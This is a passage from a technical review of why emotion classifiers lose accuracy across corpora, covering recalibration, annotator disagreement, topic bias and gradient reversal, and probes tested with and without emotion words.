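| isotonic regression | labelled texts | .023 |

The prevalence shift is the prior correction explained earlier, which adds a constant computed from the two corpora's label frequencies. For fear, going from XED to BRIGHTER, the constant is between 2.1 and 2.4, so a probability of .10 becomes roughly .5. A fitted intercept also adds a constant but chooses the value that best fits labelled target texts. Platt scaling adds a slope:

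corrected log-odds = a × original log-odds + b

Isotonic regression can fit any function that never decreases, and does so by pooling, as in the example with four texts. This flexibility means it can overfit small samples, as *On the Calibration of Nested Dichotomies for Large Multiclass Tasks* (2018) notes, but it still gave the best average result here.

The prevalence shift halves the excess to .055 and improves 28 of the 30 comparisons. The fitted intercept removes about 72% of the excess, leaving .031. Both corrections only add a constant, so the difference between them comes entirely from the size of that constant, and the prevalences often give the wrong one. Adding Platt scaling's slope reduces the excess very little further, so most of the repairable error is a constant shift.

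Öhman and Koufakou attribute about half of the error to base rates. That may overstate the effect of prevalence, at least for transfer from XED to BRIGHTER. If only prevalence had changed, F1 at a fixed threshold would be higher where an emotion is more common. Fear, joy, sadness and surprise are all more common in BRIGHTER than in XED, so the XED model's F1 for them should have risen. Instead, its average F1 falls from .555 on XED to .023 on BRIGHTER with the same thresholds. The model must therefore score texts with the same label differently in the two corpora. Adjusting the scores for prevalence helps because it raises scores that are too low, whatever the cause.

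The same problem could explain why expectation–maximisation (EM) fails. Saerens and colleagues used this iterative procedure to estimate the target prevalence from unlabelled texts. Suppose fear makes up 11% of the source and 58% of the target, but the model gives the target texts an average fear probability of only .06 because they express fear in unfamiliar ways. EM's first estimate of the target prevalence is then 6%. Because this is below the 11% in the source, EM lowers every fear score, and each new estimate falls further below the true 58%.

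EM can work well in other settings. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes EM with suitable calibration as the best-performing method in earlier tests. It also says that EM needs a fully calibrated classifier whose probabilities on the target texts are reasonably accurate. Calibrating on source texts, as Öhman and Koufakou did in one version, can't ensure that.

### Where a constant is enough

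How much a fitted intercept helps depends greatly on the direction of transfer. From BRIGHTER to GoEmotions, it cuts the excess Brier score from .172 to .008, and neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression improves on that. The results in this direction are also fairly close to what a change in prevalence alone would produce. The BRIGHTER model's AUROC falls from .888 on BRIGHTER to .855 on GoEmotions, whereas the GoEmotions model's falls from .950 on GoEmotions to .773 on BRIGHTER.

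An excess of .008 sounds negligible, but the Brier score leaves little room for error on rare emotions. If 2% of texts express fear, giving every text a probability of .02 scores just under .02, so even a perfect model could improve on it by less than that. Other measures show that the BRIGHTER model is still much worse than the native one. Even with new thresholds, its F1 on GoEmotions is .243, against .569. Its average precision is .170, against .595. (Average precision goes down the ranking from the top and averages the precision at each text that has the label.)

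From XED to BRIGHTER, the excess falls only from .191 to .081 with an intercept and to .047 with isotonic regression. Three of the five emotions show how different the remaining errors are:

| Emotion | Rank correlation of heads | Excess, uncorrected | Excess, intercept | Excess, Platt | Excess, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fear | .799 | .404 | .094 | .098 | .039 |
| joy | .445 | .143 | .080 | .080 | .047 |
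| surprise | .329 | .166 | .097 | .089 | .073 |

Fear has by far the largest error before correction, but isotonic regression removes 90% of it. Most of that reduction comes from a constant correction, and a curve reduces the error more than a straight line does, much as in the invented example of an increasing relation. For surprise, isotonic regression leaves 44% of the error. The table doesn't assign either emotion to a level of equivalence, because the levels describe how two classifiers' scores are related, while these corrections fit one model's scores to human labels.

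Fitting an intercept or Platt scaling requires few labels in some corpora. For XED, about 50 random labelled texts gave nearly the same result as the whole development set. GoEmotions needed more, because a small random sample often contains no example of a rare emotion. If 2% of texts express fear, the chance that 25 random texts include none is 60%. When Öhman and Koufakou made sure each sample contained texts with and without the label, 25 were almost enough. With BRIGHTER as the target, larger samples hardly helped, so the remaining error must have a cause other than sample size.

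### Discrimination that recalibration can't restore

None of these corrections reverses the order of two texts, so none can repair a poor ranking. Overall, the transferred models lose 55.3% of native discrimination, as measured by the discrimination component of the Brier score. The median loss is 63.0%, and 22 of the 30 comparisons lose at least half. For surprise, the loss is 81.7%.

The transferred models lose an average of .024 in discrimination, or 55.3%, which implies native discrimination of about .043 and leaves them with about .019. This loss accounts for nearly all of the average excess error of .023 that remains after isotonic regression. Isotonic regression removes most of the miscalibration, and the remaining error comes from how the models order the texts.

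The heads' rank agreement only weakly predicts where discrimination will be lost, with a correlation of −.275 across the 30 comparisons. When an emotion is rare, two heads can rank the few relevant texts very differently and still agree closely overall, because they agree about the many irrelevant ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 texts are fearful. One head ranks those 20 at the top, while the other scatters them at random through the upper half and leaves all the other texts in the same order. The two rankings correlate at about .99, since 980 texts have barely moved, but the AUROC falls from 1 to about .75.

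High agreement between heads is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work on a new corpus, so Öhman and Koufakou recommend also checking discrimination against target labels. When target labels aren't available, low agreement is still useful because it indicates differences that recalibration won't fix.

### The rise from .023 to .562

The XED model's F1 on BRIGHTER rises from .023 to .562 when its thresholds are chosen on BRIGHTER. At .023, the model assigned almost no labels and found only about 1% of the texts it should have. The native model reaches .702, an ordinary score for this corpus. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the same data, in which a RoBERTa model trained by the organisers scored .708 and the two best teams scored .823.

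The new thresholds look less impressive compared with a baseline that assigns every label to every text. The prevalences used here come from Neumann and colleagues' report on BRIGHTER's training texts, and those in the test texts may differ slightly.

| Emotion | Prevalence in BRIGHTER | F1 if every text gets the label |
|---|---|---|
| anger | 12.0% | .21 |
| fear | 58.2% | .74 |
| joy | 24.3% | .39 |
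| sadness | 31.7% | .48 |
| surprise | 30.3% | .47 |
| average | | .46 |

Assigning every label to every text would produce about four fifths of the rise from .023 to .562. The XED model with new thresholds beats this baseline by .10, and the native model beats it by .24. The XED model's gain over the baseline is therefore a little over 40% of the native model's gain, although its full score is 80% of the native model's score.

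The baseline also matters when comparing emotions. With new thresholds, the XED model's F1 is .033 below the native model's for fear, .122 for joy and .206 for surprise. The gap for fear was bound to be fairly small, because a threshold low enough to flag every text already gives an F1 of about .74. Its standard deviation across training runs was also .062, almost twice the gap. The high rank correlation is better evidence that the XED model recognises much of what BRIGHTER's annotators call fear. For surprise, the baseline is much lower, and the gap of .206 is consistent with the other evidence that the model ranks the texts badly.

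### Different labels or different texts?

The heads were tested on the same texts, so differences in test data can't explain their disagreement, but their training texts and labels both differed. The XED head learned surprise from film dialogue, and the BRIGHTER head learned it largely from people telling stories. The two groups of annotators may have meant different things by surprise, or they may have meant the same thing and the XED head may fail to recognise it in stories because it has seen so few. Either would lower the rank correlation, and Öhman and Koufakou acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between the two explanations.

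Öhman and Koufakou tested whether BRIGHTER's way of combining its raters' answers explained the transferred models' errors. In 608 of 5,623 texts, the individual raters' answers include opposing emotions, but the published labels don't show the conflict. The transferred models made larger errors on these texts, which suggested that the missing information mattered, but the difference disappeared in a comparison of only texts with exactly the same published labels.

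They also looked for mistakes in the training labels that might be hurting the native models' performance. They had a large language model review suspicious labels and retrained the native models on the revised data, but performance did not improve consistently. This result is weak evidence about the quality of the labels, because the revision changed only 62 training texts across the three corpora.

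These results all come from three English corpora and one encoder, the base version of RoBERTa. A stronger encoder might recover some of the lost discrimination by recognising surprise in unfamiliar kinds of text, but it could not recover what was lost because annotators disagreed. To find out which problem is larger for surprise, researchers could have new annotators follow XED's instructions to label the 103 BRIGHTER texts that the BRIGHTER head ranks high and the XED head ranks low. If the new annotators saw surprise in about 64% of these texts, as BRIGHTER's annotators did, the XED head would be failing to recognise it. If they saw it in hardly any, the label would mean something different in the two corpora.

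## What annotation studies show about the labels

A classifier that copied its source annotators perfectly would still score lower on a target corpus whose annotators judge the same texts differently. Several studies show how large this drop could be by comparing the labels different people give the same texts, or the answers the same people give to different questions about them.

### Readers guessing what an author felt

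Troiano, Padó and Klinger compared writers' own emotions with readers' guesses in *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English* (2019). They gave crowd workers one of seven emotions and asked them to complete a sentence such as "I felt joy when/because ...". This produced 1,001 descriptions in English (enISEAR) and 1,001 in German (deISEAR), with 143 per emotion in each language. They then removed the emotion word and asked five other people which of the seven emotions the writer had most likely felt.

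All five readers chose the author's emotion for 499 of the English descriptions and 505 of the German ones. At least three did so for 782 English and 788 German descriptions. For 74 English descriptions, none of the five did. These counts mean that a single reader was right about 75% of the time in English and 76% in German.

English readers recognised joy 99% of the time but shame only 47%. Joy was easy to recognise because it was the only positive emotion on the list. Shame is similar to guilt, which accounted for 35% of readers' answers to shame descriptions. Some texts also fit several emotions. One writer described feeling shame "when my daughter was rude to my wife", but a reader could just as well expect anger or sadness.

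Readers did worse on crowd-enVENT, a later English corpus of the same type, with twelve emotions and a "no emotion" option. Five readers judged each of 1,200 descriptions. They agreed with the author 50% of the time and with each other 52%. The longer list probably explains much of the fall from 75%, since readers often chose pride, relief or surprise where the author had reported joy. Other errors were larger, as when all five readers guessed sadness for an author who was proud of having put together a funeral service for an aunt.

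Agreement also varied slightly with the readers' gender and age. Pairs of women agreed more than pairs of men did (F1 of .52 against .45), mainly about shame and guilt. Differences by age were smaller.

### Emotion experienced, expressed and perceived

People may feel one emotion during an event and express another when writing about it. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected 7,200 social media posts, each with text and an image, from 1,101 participants. The participants labelled both the emotion they had felt during the event and the one they had expressed in the post. For 1,440 of the posts, three readers each tried to reconstruct the participant's answers. Bagdon and colleagues also trained a model on the participants' labels for the other 5,760 posts.

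| Comparison, expressed emotion | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| one reader with another reader | .57 |
| one reader with the author | .47 |
| majority of three readers with the author | .48 |
| model given the post, with the author | .51 |
| model given the author's description of the event, with the author | .60 |

Taking a majority vote among readers added only .01. It should have helped much more if readers had missed the author's emotion through carelessness, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. Readers also agreed with each other more than with the author, so they must often have made the same wrong guess.

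Missing information explains part of this. Readers described the event they thought was behind each post, and Bagdon and colleagues compared these descriptions with the author's. Readers had an F1 of .34 where the two descriptions were least alike and .61 where they were most alike. This alone is weak evidence, because a post that makes the event clear may also make the emotion clear. But the model's F1 also rose, from .51 to .60, when it received the author's description of the event instead of the post.

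In about 10% of posts, the main emotion the writer felt differed from the main emotion expressed. Readers' F1 was .25 lower on these posts, but such posts are too few to explain most of the disagreement.

A classifier trained on reader labels that perfectly reproduced the readers' majority answer would score .48 against the authors' labels. The native model, trained on the authors' labels, scores only .51, so the transfer ratio would be 94% despite the low score. The score is low mostly because it is hard to tell from the posts what their authors meant to express, and much less because of the switch between readers and authors.

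### Rating the writer's feelings or the reader's

In the studies above, the writers of the texts reported their own emotions. Annotators can also guess what the writer felt and, as a separate task, rate the effect on readers. The writer's and readers' emotions may have little in common. A journalist who reports that Italy has beaten France in the World Cup final may feel nothing, while Italian and French readers feel opposite emotions.

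Buechel and Hahn (2017), in *Readers vs. Writers vs. Texts*, compared two tasks, rating the writer's emotion and rating the reader's, on 40 sentences from film reviews and 40 from a mixture of genres. They recruited 80 people for each combination of task and text type, and excluded about a third for poor answers to trial questions. The rest rated valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control a person feels). They measured agreement by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everybody else's. Agreement was higher for the writer's emotion (.53 on the reviews and .43 on the mixed sentences) than for the reader's (.40 and .36).

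*EmoBank* (2017), a later study by the same team, had crowd workers rate 10,062 sentences. Agreement was higher for the reader's emotion (.634) than for the writer's (.605), the reverse of the earlier result.

The wording of the questions may explain the reversal. Annotators in the pilot rated how they themselves felt after reading a sentence, which invites personal reactions, whereas EmoBank's annotators rated how people would feel on average. EmoBank also added hints to the instructions for the writer's emotion, for example that sentences in the past tense or third person tend to express rather neutral feelings, and cut the scales from nine points to five. Agreement therefore depends on the instructions as well as on the texts and the emotion.

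For EmoBank, Buechel and Hahn correlated each rater with an average of up to five ratings that included the rater's own. Five people answering at random would each correlate with their average at 1/√5, or about .45, so EmoBank's higher figures aren't evidence that its raters agreed more than those in the pilot.

### Two perspectives on the same headlines

These studies measure agreement between people, but Klinger's grid also shows how a change of perspective affects a transferred classifier. The headlines in *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019) have one set of labels for the reader's emotions and another for those of the experiencer, a person in the news. The model trained on experiencer labels scores 49% as high as the reader model when both are tested on reader labels, and the reader model scores 37% as high as the experiencer model when both are tested on experiencer labels.

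Because both sets of labels are for the same headlines, differences between them can't come from topic, vocabulary or style. If fear is more common in the reader labels than in the experiencer labels, that too must come from the labelling. In the terms used earlier, there is concept shift but no covariate shift. A comparison of two corpora can't rule out these differences in the texts.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The reader model's macro-F1 on its own labels is only .17, so the 49% corresponds to a score of about .08, and a change of .02 in that score would move the ratio by 12 points. The 37% is also hard to interpret, because a model that predicts readers' emotions this poorly would probably do badly on any other labels.

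Perspective also seems to matter less when a model is trained on many corpora. Klinger trained two versions of a pooled model and gave one a marker for whose emotion to predict. Across 27 sets of human labels, the marker raised average macro-F1 only from .514 to .526. Many corpora record a single perspective, so the model may often be able to infer the perspective from the kind of text.

### How aggregation rules change a corpus

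The rule for combining annotators' answers can change the labels, even if the annotators and their question stay the same. In an invented example, three annotators read 100 tweets and decide whether each is angry.

| Annotators who see anger | Tweets |
|---|---|
| none | 40 |
| one | 25 |
| two | 15 |
| all three | 20 |

If one vote is enough, as in the version of SSEC that Bostan and Klinger used, 60 tweets are labelled angry. A majority rule gives 35, and unanimity gives 20. A classifier that reproduced the unanimous labels perfectly would find 20 of the 60 tweets labelled angry under the one-vote rule, so its precision would be 1, its recall .33 and its F1 .50. A classifier that reproduced the one-vote labels perfectly would also have an F1 of .50 when scored against the unanimous labels, with a recall of 1 and a precision of .33.

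But if the classifier's scores rose with the number of votes, its AUROC would be 1 under all three rules, and a new threshold would recover the whole loss. So a difference in aggregation can produce the pattern Öhman and Koufakou found for fear, with similar rankings but very different numbers of positive labels.

The unanimity rule for Tales goes further by removing texts. It keeps only 1,280 of 15,302 sentences (8%), and presumably few of those are hard to judge.

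Such a filter also changes how common each emotion is. Troiano and colleagues kept all their descriptions regardless of agreement, so joy and shame each make up 14% of enISEAR. Had they kept only the 499 descriptions on which all five readers matched the author, joy would have made up 27% and shame 5%. The filtered and full corpora would differ in their texts and label frequencies, even though the same people wrote and read the descriptions.

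### Disagreement in GoEmotions

Demszky and colleagues report that at least two raters chose the same label for 94% of the comments in GoEmotions, but at least three did so for only 31%. The 94% figure is high partly because comments on which the first three raters disagreed completely went to two more raters, which gave those comments another chance at a matching label.

*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) reports 194,412 annotations for the 54,263 comments in the usual training, validation and test sets, an average of 3.58 per comment. If every comment had either three or five raters, about 29% needed the extra two.

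Annotators in GoEmotions agree most on gratitude, admiration and amusement, and least on grief and nervousness. Agreement tends to be lower for rare emotions, but it is fairly high for fear, which is rare, and fairly low for annoyance, which is common. A classifier trained on GoEmotions may therefore transfer to a corpus with fewer labels more easily for some emotions than for others, even if their F1 scores in GoEmotions are similar.

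Individual ratings are the best evidence of which labels raters disagree on, because the published labels leave out most of the disagreement. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) groups 6,567 GoEmotions comments by how many different labels their raters gave them. Of these, 1,434 comments (22%) have a single label, and 1,591 (24%) have four or more. An additional label is not always a disagreement, since one rater could choose several.

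### Errors or legitimate variation

Researchers interpret disagreement between annotators in two ways. It may be error, which better annotators or a correction method would remove. Or people may legitimately read the same text differently, which some researchers call human label variation (*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, 2022).

Some annotators' ratings are certainly wrong. About 10% of the ratings for EmoBank were the lowest possible on all three scales, meaning complete unhappiness, calm and powerlessness. Buechel and Hahn considered most of these fraudulent and deleted them all, accepting that they might lose a few honest ones. GoEmotions raters could also miss what a writer meant because they saw each comment without its thread or the name of the forum.

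Attempts to correct labels give weaker evidence. *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets* (2023) reports that adding a method for correcting suspect labels during training raised scores on GoEmotions. But these scores measure agreement with the majority label, so treating minority answers as mistakes could raise them even if every minority answer was reasonable.

Öhman and Koufakou revised a small number of labels, with mixed effects. The GoEmotions classifier improved slightly on all three of their measures after 64 label changes on 31 training texts, while the BRIGHTER classifier got worse. They had picked suspicious texts, so the number of changes doesn't show how common errors are in GoEmotions.

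People disagree in consistent ways that random mistakes would not produce, which is evidence that the variation is legitimate. Readers confuse shame with guilt much more often than with joy, and five readers can agree on sadness where the author felt pride. Demszky and colleagues looked for independent dimensions on which raters agreed in GoEmotions and found 27 significant ones, as many as the dataset has emotions. Raters can thus tell the emotions apart in general and still disagree about a particular comment.

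Some answers are still better than others. The five readers who guessed sadness were wrong about what the author felt, though their guess was reasonable given the text. Whether their guess counts as an error depends on whether the label should record the author's emotion or the impression the text makes.

### When a low score is a model's fault

Errors and legitimate variation in labels affect a transferred model's score differently. Suppose a transferred model gives the correct yes-or-no answer for 80% of the target texts, and the native model for 90%. If a random 10% of the test labels are wrong, the measured scores fall to 74% and 82%. The transfer ratio barely changes, from 89% to 90%, because the errors lower both scores. Random errors in test labels are therefore unlikely to explain much of the loss in Klinger's grid, where the typical transferred model reaches 65% of the native score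 on the same kind of text.

A consistent difference between source and target annotators, such as whether mild worry counts as fear, lowers only the transferred model's score, because the native model can learn the target's rule from its training data. The same happens if the target annotators make a consistent mistake, since the native model is scored as correct when it repeats the mistake. Cleaning the labels would help with the mistake. If the difference is legitimate, the transferred model has not failed at its original task, but it is still wrong for anyone who needs the target's definition of fear.

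Comparing classifiers with people helps to show which low scores are due to the model. Troiano and colleagues trained a bag-of-words classifier on ISEAR and tested it on enISEAR, with the emotion words hidden. Both corpora consist of self-reports for a given emotion, so their labels should mean much the same thing. The classifier labelled 47% of the descriptions correctly, compared with 75% for a single reader.

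| Emotion | Readers' recall | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| joy | .99 | .67 |
| sadness | .86 | .58 |
| fear | .83 | .57 |
| anger | .74 | .27 |
| guilt | .73 | .41 |
| disgust | .60 | .45 |
| shame | .47 | .32 |

Recall and F1 are different measures, so small differences between the columns mean little. The classifier scored similarly badly on anger (.27) and shame (.32), but the readers' results suggest different explanations. Readers recognised anger in about three quarters of the angry descriptions, so the texts contain evidence that the classifier missed. They recognised shame in less than half of the shame descriptions, so a better classifier might not gain much there.

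A model can, however, outperform human readers. In Bagdon and colleagues' study, the model matched the labels writers gave their own posts significantly better than individual readers did. It had been trained on thousands of posts labelled this way, while the readers had only the post in front of them.

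## Tests for topic words and emotion words as shortcuts

A model trained on thousands of posts from one group of people may have learned how emotions show in writing, but it may also have learned which topics those people tended to choose when a researcher asked them for a sad or joyful event. Both count equally towards its score on a test from the same corpus. Researchers have tried to separate the two by withholding a topic from the training data, by deleting emotion words, and by examining a language model's internal representations of a text.

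### Topics and emotions in six corpora

Many ways of collecting emotional texts tie topics to emotions. People who are asked for a sad event tend to recall an important one, such as a death, and a search for political hashtags returns tweets about a handful of disputes. Wegge and Klinger (2023), in *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification*, suspected that classifiers learn these ties and that this partly explains why they do badly on other corpora. One of their examples is "I organized the service for my aunt's funeral." Pride fits this sentence better than sadness, but a classifier may predict sadness if most texts about funerals in its training data are labelled sad.

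Wegge and Klinger studied ISEAR, enISEAR, crowd-enVENT, SSEC, Tales and APPReddit, a corpus of 780 Reddit posts with appraisal labels only. They used BERTopic to find topics. It represents each text as a list of numbers, groups texts with similar numbers, and lists the most typical words of each group, ignoring the emotion labels. It found between 8 and 13 topics per corpus, which Wegge and Klinger named by hand. The topics in ISEAR are love, exams, death, shame, school, animals, alcohol, accidents, fear and theft. One group in Tales is not a topic in the usual sense, because it is based on the words "thou", "thee" and "thy". Many texts fit no group, including 31% of those in ISEAR and 62% of those in Tales.

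Wegge and Klinger measured the tie between a topic t and an emotion e with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log[P(t, e) / (P(t) × P(e))] / −log P(t, e)

The numerator compares how often a topic and an emotion occur together with how often they would by chance. NPMI is 0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they only occur together and −1 if they never do. Suppose 10% of texts are about death and 14% are sad. If 1.4% of texts are both, as expected by chance, NPMI is 0. If 8% are both, it is about .69.

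In ISEAR, death is associated with sadness, alcohol and animals with disgust, accidents with fear, and exams with joy. Alcohol seldom appears with joy, and love seldom appears with fear. In crowd-enVENT, dogs are associated with disgust and driving with fear, but these associations are weaker, perhaps because its creators took steps to get more varied descriptions.

### Training without one topic

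These correlations don't show that classifiers rely on topics, so Wegge and Klinger tested for this. For each topic in a corpus, they trained a RoBERTa classifier on the other topics, then tested it on both those topics and the one left out. The table gives average F1 in percent for the five corpora with emotion labels, along with the results of two attempted remedies, word removal and gradient reversal.

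| Corpus | Ordinary training: seen | unseen | Word removal: seen | unseen | Gradient reversal: seen | unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISEAR | 68 | 59 | 70 | 59 | 71 | 65 |
| enISEAR | 74 | 69 | 69 | 54 | 72 | 68 |
| SSEC | 47 | 46 | 39 | 37 | 25 | 23 |
| Tales | 85 | 84 | 85 | 84 | 83 | 82 |
| crowd-enVENT | 55 | 51 | 55 | 51 | 57 | 54 |
| average | 66 | 62 | 64 | 57 | 62 | 58 |

With ordinary training, every classifier does worse on the unseen topic. The gap is 9 points on ISEAR and 4 points on average.

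The 1-point gap on Tales is only weak evidence that topics don't matter there, because 84% of the sentences in this version of the corpus are labelled "no emotion". If the averages are micro-F1, as Wegge and Klinger's more detailed results are, a classifier that always predicted "no emotion" would score about 84.

The gap on ISEAR may overstate the effect of topic, because withholding a topic also changes the label frequencies. ISEAR has 1,096 sad texts, and death is one of its three largest topics. A classifier trained without the texts about death sees fewer sad texts, and is then tested on a topic where an unusually large share of the texts are sad. When death was withheld, scores also fell on all the other topics, so the classifier had lost more than vocabulary about death.

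### Gradient reversal

For word removal, Wegge and Klinger replaced the ten most typical words of each topic with dots. For theft, these included "stealing", "thief" and "cash". This did not help with unseen topics in ISEAR and lowered F1 on enISEAR from 69 to 54, presumably because the words also carried useful information about the emotion.

Gradient reversal works on the classifier's internal representation of a text instead. Domain-adversarial networks use it to hide which corpus a text comes from, and Wegge and Klinger used it to hide the topic. They added a second output layer, which predicts the topic from the same representation that the emotion layer uses. Training then computes two gradients for the encoder's weights. One, g_emotion, is the change in the weights that would increase the emotion error fastest, and the other, g_topic, does the same for the topic error. Training normally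 moves the weights against both gradients, which reduces both errors. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the topic gradient before it reaches the encoder:

new weights = old weights − step size × (g_emotion − λ × g_topic)

Each step therefore makes the representation more useful for predicting the emotion and less useful for predicting the topic. The topic layer still trains normally, so it keeps learning to predict the topic from whatever information remains. The number λ sets how strongly the encoder suppresses the topic. Wegge and Klinger tried values from 0.1 to 3 and chose 0.1 because performance fell significantly at every higher value.

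A classifier trained without texts about death labelled a text about a close friend's unexpected death as joy. Wegge and Klinger suspect that it had learned to associate the word "friends" with joy from texts about love. With gradient reversal, the classifier correctly labelled the text as sadness, but it still labelled "Passing an exam I did not expect to pass" as fear, when the writer had felt joy.

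Wegge and Klinger conclude that gradient reversal "proved to be useful" against topic bias. Their figures support this for ISEAR, where F1 on unseen topics rises from 59 to 65, and to a lesser extent for crowd-enVENT. The method lowers F1 by a point or two on enISEAR and Tales, and halves it on SSEC, from 46 to 23. The average over the five corpora falls from 62 to 58. Without SSEC, it rises by only 1.5 points. The gap between seen and unseen topics shrinks from 4 points to about 3.

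For SSEC, they suggest that the classifier had relied so heavily on topics that too little other information remained. This is hard to reconcile with the 1-point gap under ordinary training, since a classifier that depended on topics should do badly on a new one. The classifier could depend on topics and still show a small gap if the topics in SSEC overlap, so that training on tweets about Clinton helps it classify tweets about Trump. Alternatively, training may have gone wrong on this corpus at the chosen value of λ.

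The method also has an inherent limit: hiding the topic removes more information about emotion the more closely the two are tied. If every text about death were sad and no other texts were, a representation that hid whether a text was about death would also hide whether it was sad.

### Topic and the size of cross-corpus losses

On an unseen topic, the average classifier keeps about 94% of its F1, and the ISEAR classifier keeps 87%. In Klinger's 2026 grid, a typical XLM-R model keeps 65% of the native score on another corpus with the same kind of text and 53% on one with a different kind. At the grid's average in-corpus score of .52, that is a loss of roughly 18 to 24 points, compared with 4 for an unseen topic. One unseen topic therefore can't explain the usual loss between corpora.

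Topics could still reduce performance between corpora more than this test suggests. Withholding a topic removes a cue, but a new corpus can reverse it. For instance, exams might go with joy in ISEAR but with dread in students' posts. A new corpus can also replace nearly all the topics at once, whereas Wegge and Klinger replaced one of 8 to 13. During pre-training on other text, RoBERTa had presumably also learned a link between death and sadness that withholding the topic did not remove.

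Wegge and Klinger expected that training with gradient reversal on one corpus might improve transfer to another, but they left testing this to future work.

### Removing emotion words

Emotion words such as "angry" and "sad" are a more direct cue than topics. A classifier can do very well within a corpus by learning little else, as the one trained on Emotion-Stimulus did. Removing these words shows how much other evidence a text contains.

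The 2018 Implicit Emotion Shared Task (IEST) was a competition to predict emotions from tweets without their emotion words. The organisers took tweets that contained "sad", "happy", "disgusted", "surprised", "angry", "afraid" or a synonym and deleted that word. Competitors had to predict which of the six emotions the missing word expressed (*IIIDYT at IEST 2018*, 2018). The dataset contained 191,731 tweets, according to *CEFER* (2022). *Amobee at IEST 2018* (Rozental, Fleischer and Kelrich, 2018) describes the winning system, which combined several models, including a language model trained on tweets. It reached a macro-F1 of .71, so the emotion can often be predicted from the rest of the tweet.

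Some of that evidence may be grammatical. "Afraid" fits "I was ___ of the dark" much better than "happy" does, whatever the writer felt. The competitors also trained their systems on tweets with the emotion word already removed. The result shows what a classifier can learn when that word is missing. An ordinary classifier sees emotion words in many of its training texts, so it may never learn to use the other evidence.

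The result of such a test also depends on which words the researchers remove. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) masks only words that writers use to describe their own emotions. It removes "angry" from "I have felt extremely angry" but leaves "sad" in "I feel he was sad." *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) instead uses short scenes written without emotion words, and checks them against a lexicon that links about 14,000 English words to emotions. Words linked to emotions were slightly rarer in the emotional scenes (6.0%) than in neutral ones (7.1%). For six of the lexicon's eight emotions, the word counts did not differ significantly between scenes written for different emotions, and for the other two they differed only weakly. Counting these words would therefore give a classifier almost no information about a scene's emotion.

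Ordinary classifiers do very badly on CHIARO, a recent set of texts of this kind (Bommana, Saim and Jiang, 2026, *Chiaroscuro for Emotions*). In each of its 1,000 scenes, one event makes one person feel good and another feel bad. For example, the winner of a raffle takes the prize while the runner-up argues with the staff. A language model wrote the scenes from Reddit posts about personal conflicts and was barred from using about seventy words and phrases, including "happy", "frowns" and "slumped shoulders". Two annotators then chose one of five positive emotions for one person and one of five negative emotions for the other.

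A ModernBERT classifier that Junqué de Fortuny trained on GoEmotions scored a macro-F1 of 79.6% on GoEmotions comments with the same ten labels, but 29.0% on CHIARO. Random guessing among five options would be right 20% of the time. CHIARO's scenes do contain evidence of the emotions, since the annotators scored 93.0% against the labels they had agreed on together, and the best prompted language model scored 67.3%.

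Bommana and colleagues attribute the fall to the need to identify which person feels which emotion. Their scoring method makes this doubtful, because for each person they considered only the classifier's scores for the five emotions on the correct side, positive or negative. The classifier therefore didn't have to work out who was pleased and who was upset, but it still usually failed to choose correctly between emotions such as pride and relief.

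The missing emotion words could explain that failure, but so could other differences between the datasets. CHIARO's scenes are machine-written third-person narratives, while GoEmotions consists of Reddit comments, mostly about the writer's own reactions. When Bommana and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on CHIARO itself, it got 69.5% of held-out cases right, so a model can learn from 1,600 examples much of what the GoEmotions classifier lacked. A cleaner test of reliance on emotion words would score one classifier on the same texts with and without those words.

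### What a probe can show

Researchers can also look for shortcuts by examining a language model's internal representations. As the model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that takes one of these lists as input. Researchers train the probe on labelled texts without changing the language model. If the probe then labels new texts correctly, the layer must contain information about the emotion in a form that a simple classifier can use.

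The model's answers don't always reflect that information. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) found that a probe on the smallest Qwen3 model was right for 72% of texts, while the prompted model was right for 51%. For the largest of the four Qwen3 models they tested, the figures were 81% and 79%. Their labels came from another Qwen3 model, so the probe results measure agreement with a language model rather than with human annotators.

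Probes can measure fairly directly how much emotion words contribute. In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) trained probes on crowd-enVENT and on a "hidden" version of it, in which the emotion words are presumably masked. When the prompt asked for the emotion, the best probe on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was right for 81% of the normal texts and 73% of the hidden ones. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the figures were 79% and 67%. If the two versions differ only in the masking, removing emotion words lowers accuracy by about 8 points for the larger model and 12 for the smaller one, but leaves most of the information about the emotion intact.

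### Training probes with and without emotion words

Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested transfer between texts with and without emotion words. The keyword-rich set consists of 80 descriptions from crowd-enVENT that contain words such as "furious". The keyword-free set consists of 96 scenes that Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote for the study. In one scene, a table is set for two, and one plate sits untouched beside a man's photograph and a small urn. Both sets cover eight emotions. For each of six language models, Keeman trained one probe on each set and tested it on both sets. The table gives the AUROC scores.

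| Language model | Keyword-free texts: native probe | probe from keyword-rich texts | Keyword-rich texts: native probe | probe from keyword-free texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instruction-tuned | .933 | .809 | .999 | .924 |
| Llama 1B, base | .954 | .852 | 1.000 | .961 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | .981 | .925 | 1.000 | .950 |
| Llama 8B, base | .988 | .927 | 1.000 | .947 |
| Gemma 9B, instruction-tuned | .987 | .921 | 1.000 | .956 |
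| Gemma 9B, base | .989 | .943 | 1.000 | .958 |

In all six models, the probe trained on keyword-free texts transfers better, by about 11 points in the two small models and 1.5 to 3.5 points in the others. Keeman's explanation is that the keyword-free probe learns a purer signal of emotion, while the other partly learns to detect emotion words.

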